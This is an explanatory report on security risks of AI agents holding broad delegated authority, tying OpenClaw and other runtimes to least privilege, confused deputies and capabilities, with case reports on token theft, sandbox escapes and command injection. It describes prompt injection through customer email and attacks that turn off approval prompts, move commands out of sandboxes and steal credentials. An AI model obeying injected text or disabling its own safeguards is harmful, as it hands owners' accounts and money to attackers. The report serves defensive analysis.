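# Security risks of AI agents with broad delegated authority: evidence, earlier software platforms and least privilege

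## What an agent runtime does and what authority it holds

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies and private users now have agents that answer email, edit code, book meetings and move money. These agents need access to do such work, such as a login for the mailbox, a key for the payment service or an account on the computer where the agent runs. This power to act on someone else's behalf is called delegated authority. Many agents receive all the authority of the user who started them, so a flaw anywhere in the agent can let an attacker use all of it. Under the principle of least privilege, which computer scientists set out in the 1970s, a program should hold only the authority its job requires.

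A language model by itself can only produce text. The software around it, called the agent runtime, builds the model's input, carries out its requests and holds its credentials. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The runtime runs this loop. The paper's main example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. It appeared in November 2025 and had more than 360,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by May 2026. Much of the public evidence on agent security concerns OpenClaw and may not apply to hosted coding assistants, whose makers control the environment more tightly.

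### One request, step by step

Suppose a small online shop has an assistant that can read customer email, keep the calendar, issue refunds and run commands on its host computer through a shell. An employee asks it in a chat app to refund order 1042 because the customer's lamp arrived broken.

The message first reaches the gateway, the part of the runtime that authenticates connections and routes messages between the other parts. OpenClaw's *Security* documentation describes fairly strict defaults. The gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message on. Besides messages, a timer or an automated call from another web service can start a run.

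Next the runtime assembles the model's input from the conversation history, any relevant memory, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, memory is a set of text files with notes from earlier sessions. A tool is a program with defined arguments, such as one that searches a mailbox. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with its own code. The skill loader reads these packages, and according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop* page, loaded skills go into both the prompt and the run's environment. Anyone who can edit a skill can therefore steer the agent, and OpenClaw advises operators to treat skill folders as trusted code.

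The model now returns text. If the text is a tool call, a structured request for the runtime to do something, the tool dispatcher parses it, selects the tool and passes on the arguments. The runtime may first check permission, either automatically or by prompting the user. If the tool needs a login, the runtime takes it from the credential store. In the lamp example, the first call probably searches the mailbox for the complaint. The runtime appends the result to a list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model, which may then return calls for the payment record of order 1042 and, a round later, for the refund. The loop ends when the model signals completion or reaches a maximum number of steps, and the gateway delivers the reply to the employee.

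By then the employee's request, the customer's email and the payment record are all in one text, and only the wording distinguishes instructions from information. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mix trusted and untrusted material in this way. The list can also contain sensitive details that never appear in the chat. OpenClaw saves its transcripts to disk, where any process with access to those files can read them.

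### Whose authority the parts use

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, found that every stage of a locally installed runtime, from the prompt builder to the permission check, executes with the same privileges on the host. The skill loader can therefore reach any payment account the runtime can, though its job doesn't require it, and no internal boundary would contain a fault in one stage. Pirch and colleagues describe the same arrangement, and add that the security rules are often sentences in the prompt or checks inside the program they are supposed to restrain. This kind of authority is ambient, meaning that a program can use it simply because of the account it runs under, without naming the grant it relies on. The model often runs on a provider's servers and has no access to the host of its own, but through the dispatcher it can use all of the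 runtime's access.

Developers have long been able to build agents with a library such as LangChain or LlamaIndex, writing the rest of the program themselves and deciding what it can access. They have no need to give a shell to an agent that only answers questions about a product manual, for example. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenClaw and similar agents, such as Nanobot and PicoClaw, instead come complete with the planning loop, tools and connections to the host. These agents run with the full privileges of whoever launches them, so a user who wants an agent to have less authority must remove access.

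Ordinary programming mistakes are more serious in such a program. Zhang and colleagues give examples such as a parser that executes text from the model as code, a skill loader that unpacks an untrusted file unsafely, and a permission check that runs after the action it should have stopped. None of these mistakes is unique to AI, but in a runtime with shell access and stored logins, each can open a direct path from outside text to a privileged action.

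OpenClaw describes most rival runtimes as a single process that holds the loop, the credentials and the shell under one user account. It says its own gateway keeps the credentials and settings, while commands can run elsewhere, such as in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The standard sandbox has no network access, no administrator rights, and a core file system that programs can read but not change. However, OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* page states that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the gateway's own machine without a prompt, so the default setup is close to the single-process design.

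A sandbox restricts only what passes through it. Pirch and colleagues note that a skill escapes the restriction if it has access to an unrestricted shell or to a helper program outside the sandbox. Blocking individual tools offers even weaker protection. OpenClaw's tool policy filters tools by name, so if an operator forbids the file-writing tool but allows the shell, the agent can still write files with shell commands.

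The defaults make more sense for OpenClaw's intended use, one person with one assistant. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that when several people use one assistant, everyone who can message it shares the authority of its tools, and anyone who can edit the gateway's settings counts as a trusted operator. A trainee at the shop who is allowed to chat with the assistant can therefore, in effect, issue refunds.

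Other companies are also separating credentials from execution. OpenAI runs persistent agents with trusted control services, sandboxes and separate agent identities. Anthropic has released a version of its Claude Managed Agents that customers can host themselves (Pogorelec, 2026, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*). Self-hosting determines where credentials are stored, but the customer still decides how much each one permits.

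### Tokens, scopes and two ways in

The runtime's authority on the host comes from the user account. Its authority over remote services, such as the mailbox, comes from tokens, which are digital credentials that grant access to whoever presents them unless the service has tied them to one holder. A copied token therefore usually works as well as the original. OAuth is a widespread standard for issuing tokens without sharing a password. The user logs in at the service itself and agrees to a list of permissions, called scopes, and the service then gives the program a token. One scope might cover reading mail and another sending it.

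A credential's scope can hold even when an attacker controls the whole agent, because the service checks it. The threat model in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) relies on this, treating the credential issuer and enforcement at the resource as trusted, and the model, everything it reads and the servers that provide its tools as potentially hostile. Time limits on credentials also help. When OpenClaw sends a session to a temporary cloud machine, the machine receives credentials that last ten minutes and no permanent login for the model provider, GitHub or the cloud.

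An attacker can gain an agent's authority through its code or through the content it reads. A remote code execution flaw lets someone elsewhere run code of their choice on a machine, under the account of the program they exploited. Agents also run remote commands as an intended feature. OpenClaw's documentation describes commands sent to a paired Mac as "remote code execution on the Mac." This feature becomes a flaw if unauthorized people can send the commands.

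Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It requires no programming error. The complaint about the lamp, for example, could contain a sentence addressed to the assistant instead of the shop. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) observe in *Agentao* that this confusion once spoiled only the text of an answer, but in an agent it may trigger file operations or data transfers. OpenClaw tells operators to assume that the model can be manipulated. Its definition of a vulnerability excludes prompt injection alone, so it closes reports that show no bypass of a policy, a login check or a sandbox. These positions are consistent, but they make protection depend entirely on those other barriers, one of which is off by default.

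### Blast radius, with a counted example

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do, which engineers call the blast radius. Anthropic believes that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows whenever an agent gets more access.

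Definitions of blast radius differ. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines it as whatever one mistake or compromise can reach before someone has to authorise something new. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, cites work that defines it as all the resources a subject can access in a graph of permissions. A list of resources does not distinguish reading a backup from deleting it, so it is better to count pairs of resources and actions. A component's blast radius is then the set of pairs that an attacker who controls it can reach without a new decision by anyone outside it, including pairs reached through credentials the component can read or settings it can change.

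Because of those credentials and settings, the count proceeds in rounds. Let B₀ be the pairs that the component's own account permits. Each round adds U(Bₙ), the pairs unlocked by any credential that Bₙ exposes or any setting that Bₙ lets the attacker change:

Bₙ₊₁ = Bₙ ∪ U(Bₙ)

The count is complete when a round adds nothing. Jarmak similarly advises auditors to follow every credential, network path and delegation to its end, because a list of the tools named in the prompt misses authority the agent gets through its environment.

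*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists nine kinds of resource that an agent's tools may affect, among them files, credentials, code repositories, memory and physical devices. The shop has only some of these. The assistant's tools let it do six things: read mail, read the calendar, change the calendar, look up a payment, issue a refund and run commands. Suppose the whole runtime shares the owner's login, and an attacker takes over the skill loader, whose job includes none of those six things. Through that login, the loader can still run commands, and it can read and change ordinary files, the credential store and the runtime's settings. B₀ therefore contains seven pairs.

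The credential store then gives the attacker the logins for the mailbox, calendar and payment account, which permit more than the tools do. The mailbox login also allows sending and deleting mail, and the payment key also allows changing the bank account that receives the shop's earnings. These logins add eight pairs. In the same round, the attacker finds a login for the shop's backups in an ordinary file. It allows reading and deleting them, which adds two more pairs. The total is 17, and a further round adds none.

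Now suppose the runtime receives a grant for this one task. The grant lets it read the customer's message, look up the payment for order 1042 and refund that payment once, up to the price paid. The credential store and the settings sit in a separate process under another account, and the task has no shell. Anyone who takes over the part that handles the request can now reach three pairs, none of which exposes another credential.

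| Resource | Actions under one shared login | Pairs | Actions under the grant for order 1042 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | read, send, delete | 3 | read one message | 1 |
| Calendar | read, change | 2 | none | 0 |
| Payment account | look up payments, refund, change payout bank account | 3 | look up one payment, refund it once | 2 |
| Host computer | run commands | 1 | none | 0 |
| Ordinary files, including memory | read, change | 2 | none | 0 |
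| Credential store | read, change | 2 | none | 0 |
| Runtime settings | read, change | 2 | none | 0 |
| Backups | read, delete | 2 | none | 0 |
| Total | | 17 | | 3 |

Changing the settings gives an attacker no new access here, because the shared login already gives access to everything. The settings would matter in a runtime that kept the payment key out of the agent's reach and required an employee to approve each refund, because an attacker who could turn off the approval could then get refunds. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an advisory (a published notice of a security flaw), describes a real weakness of this type. OpenClaw protected sensitive settings with a manually maintained list, which did not keep up as settings were added. A manipulated model with access to the owner's gateway tool could therefore make lasting changes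 to settings that affect command execution and credential forwarding.

The exact figures depend on how finely one divides the actions, and some pairs are more serious than others. Under the shared login, "refund" covers every payment the shop can still return, but under the grant it covers only a single lamp. *Bounded Agents* (2026) accounts for severity by giving each resource r a weight, blast(r), between 0 and 1, and each agent a budget. An agent can reach only resources within its scope whose weight does not exceed its remaining budget. If every delegation to a sub-agent narrows the scope and leaves no more budget than the parent had, the sub-agent's blast radius is always a subset of its parent's. This result holds only if the scope accurately describes what the sub-agent can reach, so it does not apply to a sub-agent that can read its parent's token from a shared disk.

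Narrow grants have drawbacks. A person or trusted program must find the right message and order before issuing the grant, and the payment provider may offer only a single key that allows everything. For such platforms, Jarmak suggests putting a small service with limited functions in front of them or keeping a person at the destructive step. Jarmak also cites a company's account of its own agents, which made decisions on partial information because they had too little visibility, and recommends setting read access separately from write access. Even an agent limited to the three pairs could refund a lamp that was never broken, and the shop would lose the price of the lamp.

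## The theory of least privilege, confused deputies and capabilities

The grant for order 1042 is small because someone worked out what a single refund requires and withheld all other permissions. Computer scientists developed this rule in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people began to share one machine without fully trusting each other's programs. Their papers explain how narrow grants limit damage and how an outsider can misdirect a program that holds its authority legitimately. Such misdirection is harder to prevent when the program is an agent.

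### Design principles and the reference monitor

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the standard statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The rule also means that investigators have fewer programs to audit after an incident.

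Least privilege is one of eight principles in the paper, and three of the others are especially relevant to agents. One is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since. An agent runtime reuses a check in this way if it treats a user's approval of one shell command as approval of later ones.

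The principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and someone soon complains, but one in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed. OpenClaw's hand-maintained list of protected settings failed in the second way.

Separation of privilege requires two keys for one lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident or deception can open it. For the shop, an employee's approval of each refund would be the second key. Saltzer and Schroeder treated the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a sign that the design needs another look.

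*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) had already proposed a mechanism for complete mediation, called a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program or its user may do. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and the study assumed that an attacker might be a legitimate user who could write and run programs.

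Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. An attacker who can alter the monitor controls its decisions. Any program that bypasses it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. Without complete testing, nobody can know that the monitor works in all cases.

Honeywell's 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III, failed on all three counts. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely, and test teams had already broken into it. Anderson added that a failed break-in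 would have proved little, because it would have shown only that one team found no flaw.

A permission check inside an agent runtime has a similar weakness, because anyone who takes over the runtime can alter the check. Instructions to the model are weaker still. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that rules written in an agent's prompt meet none of the three requirements.

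### Leaks by a program with correct access

A reference monitor decides which data a program can read, but the program may then pass the data on. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs a service program that someone else wrote and gives it only the data it needs. Even if the system prevents all unauthorised access, the program can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by sending the data to the program's owner. Unlike bad work, which produces wrong results, a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

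The service could leak data through a message or a file that its owner can read. It could also encode a few bits in the bill for its work, or vary its use of the processor so that another program could detect the change in the machine's speed. Lampson used the term "covert channel" for a path that, like the machine's speed, was not intended to carry information.

A confined program must keep no information between calls. Lampson thought it impractical to stop leaks by forbidding the program to call any others. Instead, if it calls a program that the customer does not trust, the system must confine that program too. The customer must also be able to control what goes out through the remaining channels, such as the bill. An easier option is to accept some leakage and limit how much a covert channel can carry.

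An agent breaks most of these rules during ordinary work. The shop's assistant keeps notes between sessions, and because it has to write to customers, the shop cannot fix the content of every message in advance. Sub-agents ought to be confined as well, but in tests of coding agents, Li and colleagues found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions. Lampson worried about a service that secretly worked for its owner, but an agent from an honest developer may leak data because a stranger's email contains an instruction to do so.

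### A compiler that overwrote a billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the account "a nearly true story" with inessential details changed, so it is better as an explanation than as a historical record.

Tymshare's customers could use a Fortran compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, which also held a file called STAT where the compiler recorded statistics about the language features people used. To let the compiler write to STAT, Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX. The billing information was also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output from the compiler, and one customer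 entered BILL as the file name.

The customer had no authority to write to BILL, but the compiler did. When the compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to write to the file, the operating system found the compiler's license and allowed the write. The debugging output replaced the billing information. The access check worked as its designers intended. It established that the compiler was allowed to write to BILL, but it did not check who had chosen the file.

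Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority: its license, for writing statistics, and the customer's own access, for writing debugging output. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given write, and a program in this position is called a confused deputy.

The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse to write to SYSX either, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. A special rule for BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. This would have stopped the overwriting, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rule for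 opening a file grew to contain fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, unforgeable references that name a resource and permit specified actions on it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and no general right to SYSX. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name.

| What the compiler writes | Who chooses the file | Result with the license | Result with capabilities |
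|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics to STAT | Tymshare | The license permits it | The compiler uses its own capability for STAT |
| Debugging output to the customer's file | The customer | The customer's access permits it | The compiler uses the capability the customer passed |
| Debugging output to BILL | The customer | The license permits it, and the billing information is lost | The customer has no capability for BILL to pass |

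Something close to this is possible on Unix. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a launcher program with limited authority, which opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler.

Hardy had a stake in capabilities, since his employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on them. He reported that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, but gave no figures. He also warned that some systems had added capabilities to older mechanisms and had the disadvantages of both. Agent developers face this risk because most agents run on operating systems that use the older mechanisms.

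### Access lists and capabilities

Saltzer and Schroeder define an access control list as a list of the principals authorised to access an object. A principal is an entity, such as a user, to which a system grants authority. A capability system keeps the permissions with the program instead. In one design from the 1960s, each running computation had a numbered list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read or execute it.

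Access lists and capabilities can record the same permissions. A table with a row for each user and a column for each file can show what each user may do with each file. Each column is then an access list, and each row is a list of capabilities. Many people therefore thought the two methods were equivalent. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) disagreed in *Capability Myths Demolished*, because the table shows permissions at one moment and omits how programs use them and how they change.

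In an access-list system, a file's name gives a program no authority to use the file. That authority comes from the account the program runs under. Miller and colleagues compare this ambient authority to a door without a key that opens by itself when an authorised person walks up. In a capability system, a reference to a file includes the authority to use it, so a customer cannot name BILL to the compiler without already having access to the file.

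Access lists are also coarser than capabilities in practice. Someone has to keep them up to date, which is manageable for user accounts but not for programs that start and stop all day. Capability systems can give each running copy of a program its own authority, which Miller and colleagues consider necessary for least privilege, though not sufficient. They acknowledge that this coarseness is customary in existing systems but not required by the definition of an access list. An operator can therefore reduce it by giving an agent a separate account, but all the agent's tasks will still share that account. Any access-list system will also still separate the name of a resource from the authority to use it.

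Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that the methods differ. They defined a small programming language with two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks a program's authority when it writes to a location. Under the capability rules, the system prevents the program from obtaining a reference through which it may not write. Any program that can run under the capability rules can also run under access control, but some programs can run only under access control, such as one that stores a forbidden reference without using it.

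### Narrowing and withdrawing authority

The holder of a capability can pass on a weaker version, which is called attenuation. If A(c) is the set of actions that capability c permits, a version c′ made from it must satisfy

A(c′) ⊆ A(c)

The shop's owner might have full control of the mailbox, give the assistant a capability to read it, and let the assistant give a sub-agent access to only the message about the lamp. The sub-agent cannot recover the authority that earlier steps removed unless it gets another capability elsewhere. *Bounded Agents* derives the same kind of guarantee for its scopes and budgets.

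Withdrawing authority takes more planning, because nobody can remove a capability from the program that holds it. Miller and colleagues describe a method from 1974. If Alice wants to let Bob use a resource but may change her mind, she gives him a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes his requests to the resource. If she switches the forwarder off, Bob still has his capability, but it no longer gives him access to the resource. Anyone he shared it with loses access too. A forwarder can also attenuate authority by passing on only some requests.

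Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that withdrawing access immediately may severely disrupt someone's work, while letting the person finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that a file is sensitive. With an agent, even immediate withdrawal may come too late, because whatever the agent has read may already be in its transcript.

Agents mostly access remote services with tokens, which are only partly like capabilities. A token is a string of characters, so any program that can send text can send a token. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, and a program can pass one only to a program it can already reach. Miller and colleagues use this restriction to answer the objection that capability systems cannot confine programs. They argue that if no path connects two programs, no authority can pass between them. They accept the objection for systems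 that cannot distinguish capabilities from data. A token in an agent's transcript is just more text, which is a good reason to keep tokens out of the model's input.

### When the agent chooses the resource

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for managing confused deputies among agents on the web. Capabilities are most effective when the person who makes a request also chooses the resource. For example, an employee who selects order 1042 on a screen can pass the assistant a capability to refund that order. A customer's email cannot then redirect the refund to a different order, because the assistant has no capability to refund any other order.

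Suppose instead that the employee writes, "Deal with this morning's complaints." The assistant now has to read the emails, work out which orders they concern and choose among the capabilities it holds. An attacker can send a complaint that names someone else's expensive order. If the assistant believes the complaint, it will use a genuine capability on the order the attacker chose, without anyone having forged or stolen one. The protection in Hardy's solution is lost because the attacker could name the order without supplying the authority to act on it.

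Miller and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they wrote that removing ambient authority makes confused deputies avoidable but does not rule them out. Their example is a person who tries every key on a ring until one opens the door. To be safe, a program must use the request that came with each key to keep track of what that key is for. An agent is poorly suited to this because its model receives requests and outside material mixed together.

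In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) applies the confused deputy problem to tool calls. ("Capability" in the title means a tool that the agent can use.) Some runtimes check only that a tool exists and that its arguments have the right format. A correctly formatted account number can pass these checks even if it belongs to an attacker. The model therefore supplies both the action and the apparent authorisation for it. Mellafe Zuvic argues for checking the values in each call against rules that no model output has influenced. If the model could set its own limits, text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the limits.

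Another remedy is for the person making a request to supply the authority for it, as Tymshare's customer should have done for the compiler's debugging file. The author of a complaint could likewise supply the authority for a refund. A trusted mail program would identify the sender and attach capabilities for that person's orders only, so an email about anyone else's order would have no effect. This depends on knowing who sent the email, just as Anderson's reference monitor depends on reliable identification of every user.

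Even the right choice of resource does not prevent every attack, because an outsider may influence what the program does with it. Rajani and colleagues proved this with a formal definition of a confused deputy attack. Let Hₐ(r) be the value in location r after a program has run with attacker input a. The program is free of such attacks if, for every input a and every location r that the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

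- Hₐ(r) = H_b(r) for every other input b, so the attacker has no influence on the result.
- The attacker could have written the value Hₐ(r) to r without the program's help.

Capabilities satisfy this definition in the case of the compiler's output file, because the attacker can only name locations they can already write to. Capabilities don't satisfy it if a trusted program copies a value from a place the attacker controls into a protected location. The program uses its own capability as its author intended, but the attacker determines what it writes. The same happens if the attacker's input only decides which of two fixed values the program writes. Rajani and colleagues showed that capabilities prevent all such attacks if trusted programs never hold a reference to anything that an attacker wants to change but cannot write to directly. They also say that this restriction makes the language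 useless for almost all practical purposes.

They therefore studied provenance tracking, which gives each value a label reflecting the least trusted source that influenced it. The system blocks writes to a protected location if the value's label is too low. Tracking only direct copying adds less run-time overhead than full tracking, but it misses cases in which outside data determines which instruction runs next. With an agent, a cautious system would have to put the customer's label on everything the model produces after it reads the complaint, because any part of the email may have affected any part of the output. It would then block the lamp refund too, unless somebody made an exception.

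### Privilege for an open-ended task

Least privilege requires someone to know what access a job needs. That was a reasonable requirement for the compiler, which always wrote the same kinds of file. An agent may find out what access it needs only while doing the job, and there is a serious argument that nobody can specify its privileges in advance.

Let N(w) be the set of resource-action pairs that a task needs if the facts turn out to be w. Whoever issues the grant does not yet know the facts. If W is the set of plausible possibilities, a grant that works for all of them must contain

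G = ⋃ N(w), for every w in W

Suppose the shop connects its assistant to the courier and the stock system, and an employee asks it to sort out the complaint about order 1042. In every case the assistant must read the message and look up the payment, which makes two pairs. If the lamp is broken, it must also issue a refund. If the parcel is lost, it must track the parcel and file a claim with the courier. If the shop sent the wrong lamp, it must check the stock and create a replacement order. To cover all three cases, the grant must contain seven pairs, although a broken lamp requires only three. For a broader instruction, such as "run the shop while I'm away", G could include almost everything the owner can do.

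The shop could instead grant authority in stages. The assistant can begin with two pairs, read the complaint and then receive the authority to refund this order. Miller and colleagues show that capabilities suit this approach, because a request can carry the authority it needs and a forwarder can cut off that authority after use. In the lamp example, the assistant never holds more than three pairs.

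This is a good answer to the problem of excess authority, but someone or something must still approve each step. If the model approves its own requests, the arrangement is circular in the way Mellafe Zuvic describes, because a false complaint could produce both the refund request and its approval. A person could approve the refund instead. Saltzer and Schroeder called such a requirement a prescript, which creates an opportunity for human judgment before access. The person has to look at more than the assistant's summary, since the complaint may have shaped that too. Fixed rules can also approve steps if they use facts the complaint cannot alter, such as the price paid and the courier's delivery record. But they work only for cases the shop foresaw, which brings back part of the original difficulty.

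Approving each action separately can also miss what the actions do together. It may be reasonable to let an agent read a confidential file for one step and send an email two steps later, but together these permissions allow a leak. Withdrawing access to the file before the agent sends the email does not help if the text is still in the model's input. Deciding whether to approve the email therefore has to include checking what the agent has already read.

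The original argument is therefore more convincing for some tasks than for others. A shop can list most of the ways to settle a complaint and write rules for them. For "run the shop while I'm away", granting authority one step at a time still keeps the agent from holding authority it isn't using, but much of the protection depends on how good the approvals are.

### Misuse inside a correct grant

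Even under the narrow grant for order 1042, a customer can falsely report a broken lamp and get an authorised but undeserved refund.

Under Rajani and colleagues' definition, the customer has influenced a payment that they could not have made themselves. However, the shop wants complaints to influence refunds. Similarly, a customer who submits a longer program to the compiler may properly receive a larger bill. Rajani and colleagues let a programmer mark such code as endorsed to show that the influence is deliberate. Their definition then no longer covers that code, so someone has to make sure by other means that it produces only legitimate bills or refunds.

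Lampson likewise saw no general technical solution for a service that does its job badly, other than certifying the program. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to analyze completely, and a language model is far too large for that. Better training may make wrong refunds rarer, but it does not prove that the model will work correctly.

The grants do limit the total loss. If the assistant receives grants for n orders, and pᵢ is the limit for order i, it can wrongly refund at most p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. For 200 complaints about $40 lamps, this is $8,000, even though every refund is within its grant. A daily maximum would reduce the possible loss but delay some honest customers' refunds. The payments at least appear in the shop's records, where someone can find and question them. But if the assistant uses the mail access it needs for its job to put one customer's address in a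 reply to another, the shop may never find out.

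## Case reports: how one flaw exposed everything an agent could reach

The shop is imaginary, but researchers and companies have published real cases in which one weakness exposed most of what an agent could use. Three of the five cases below are demonstrations by researchers. In the fourth, thieves used tokens from an AI chat product to copy data from hundreds of companies. In the fifth, the models took unwanted actions without an attacker's involvement.

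### A token that controlled its own safeguards

OpenClaw's users can manage their agent from a web page called the Control UI, which connects to the gateway with a token stored in the browser. Until the end of January 2026, the page accepted a gateway address from a link. It connected to that address and sent the token as soon as it opened, so anyone who got a user to click such a link could collect the token. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces the flaw to three steps in different files, each safe by itself.

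The mistake had nothing to do with language models. The US standards agency's vulnerability database (NIST, 2026) classes it as an "Incorrect Resource Transfer Between Spheres", a category for any software that lets data cross from a trusted area to an untrusted one.

The researcher at depthfirst also found that the gateway did not check which website had started a browser connection, so a malicious page in the owner's browser could reach the gateway from the owner's own machine. Without this second flaw, a stolen token would have been little use against most owners, because a gateway normally accepts connections only from its own machine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in a public database of advisories, confirms that local-only installations were vulnerable.

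The token carried permission to administer the gateway and manage approvals, so its holder could instruct the agent as the owner would and change the settings meant to contain a misbehaving agent. One setting made OpenClaw ask the owner before it ran a dangerous command, and another kept commands inside a sandbox. The researcher used the gateway's own administrative functions to turn off the approval requests and move commands out of the sandbox, so the attack did not require a vulnerability in the sandbox itself.

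Switching on both protections therefore made an owner no safer from this attack than switching on neither. In the blast-radius count, the pairs the token permitted at the start included changing the settings, which gave access to the host computer in the next round. depthfirst describes the confirmation prompt as OpenClaw's default, while OpenClaw's documentation describes commands running without one. The difference matters for other attacks but not for this one, because anyone who holds the token can remove the prompt.

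In the demonstration, visiting one web page ran a harmless command on the victim's computer without the victim typing or approving anything. A real attacker could also have read text messages or taken keys for the payment service Stripe, depending on what the owner had connected. Neither depthfirst nor GitLab describes an attack on a real user. GitLab gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, whether an installation has no accounts attached or holds a company's payment keys.

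OpenClaw released a fix on January 30, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The Control UI now prompts the user before it connects to a new gateway address. depthfirst told users who suspected a leak to replace their tokens as well, because updating does not invalidate stolen tokens.

The fix closed one way of stealing the token, but later OpenClaw advisories reported others. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described a feature that could send gateway credentials to a model-supplied address on the same machine.

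Splitting the token in two would have narrowed the authority it granted. An everyday token could send messages to the agent, while changing the approval or sandbox settings would require a second credential that the browser did not store. This design applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege to the safeguards themselves. A thief with the everyday token could still have read private messages and misused any tool that needed no approval. But approval prompts and the sandbox would have stayed on where the owner had enabled them, and the thief would have needed another flaw to take over the host.

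### Claw Chain and the failure of the limits

In April 2026, OpenClaw patched four more flaws, which the data security company Cyera had found and named Claw Chain. The flaws were in the barriers meant to contain an agent after something else had gone wrong.

Two of the flaws came from a gap between a check and the action it was meant to protect. OpenShell, one of OpenClaw's sandbox options, checked that a file was inside a permitted folder and then opened the file in a separate step. If a program changed where the path led in the fraction of a second between the two steps, one flaw let it read files outside the folder and the other let it write them. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of reliance on an earlier check.

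The third flaw was in the check on shell commands, which examined a command before the shell had filled in parts of it, so the command that ran could differ from the one that had passed the check. The fourth flaw was that programs on the same machine could identify themselves to the runtime as acting for the owner, and the runtime did not verify this.

The owner could control the gateway's settings, its scheduled tasks and where commands ran. To gain that authority, an attacker first needed a foothold inside the sandbox, perhaps through a malicious plugin or a prompt injection. Cyera described how the attacker could then read credentials, claim to be the owner and make changes on the host that would outlast the session. This was a researcher's account of what the flaws made possible, not a report of an actual theft.

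OpenClaw fixed the identity flaw by giving the owner and other callers different tokens. The runtime now identifies callers by their tokens and ignores what they claim about themselves. This also narrows the authority granted to other programs, because a program without the owner's token can no longer use the owner's authority.

Tighter operating system permissions would have helped with the two file flaws. If the sandbox's account had been unable to read the credential files or write to the host, an attacker would have gained nothing by redirecting a path. The identity flaw is harder to address with least privilege, because even a careful record of what each caller may do is useless if a caller can choose which entry applies to it.

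### A package name and a cloud role

Bedrock AgentCore is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, for building agents. Its Code Interpreter runs an agent's code in a sandbox, and a function in the AgentCore library installs extra Python packages there. The function put each package's name into a shell command. It rejected names containing any of five characters that the shell treats as special but missed another, so part of a name could run as a command. Sergio Garcia, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, reported the problem, and *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes the findings.

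Unlike OpenClaw, this code ran in a cloud sandbox, away from anyone's personal files. Customers could give it access to their AWS accounts by attaching an execution role, which is a set of permissions, to the interpreter. The code in the sandbox then receives temporary credentials for that role. The role might only allow it to read a single folder of sales data, or it might allow it to read and delete every database the company has.

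Garcia showed that the injected commands could retrieve the role's credentials. Smith reports this as research and mentions no customer who lost data. Stolen role credentials enabled a large theft in the 2019 Capital One breach, which involved no AI agent.

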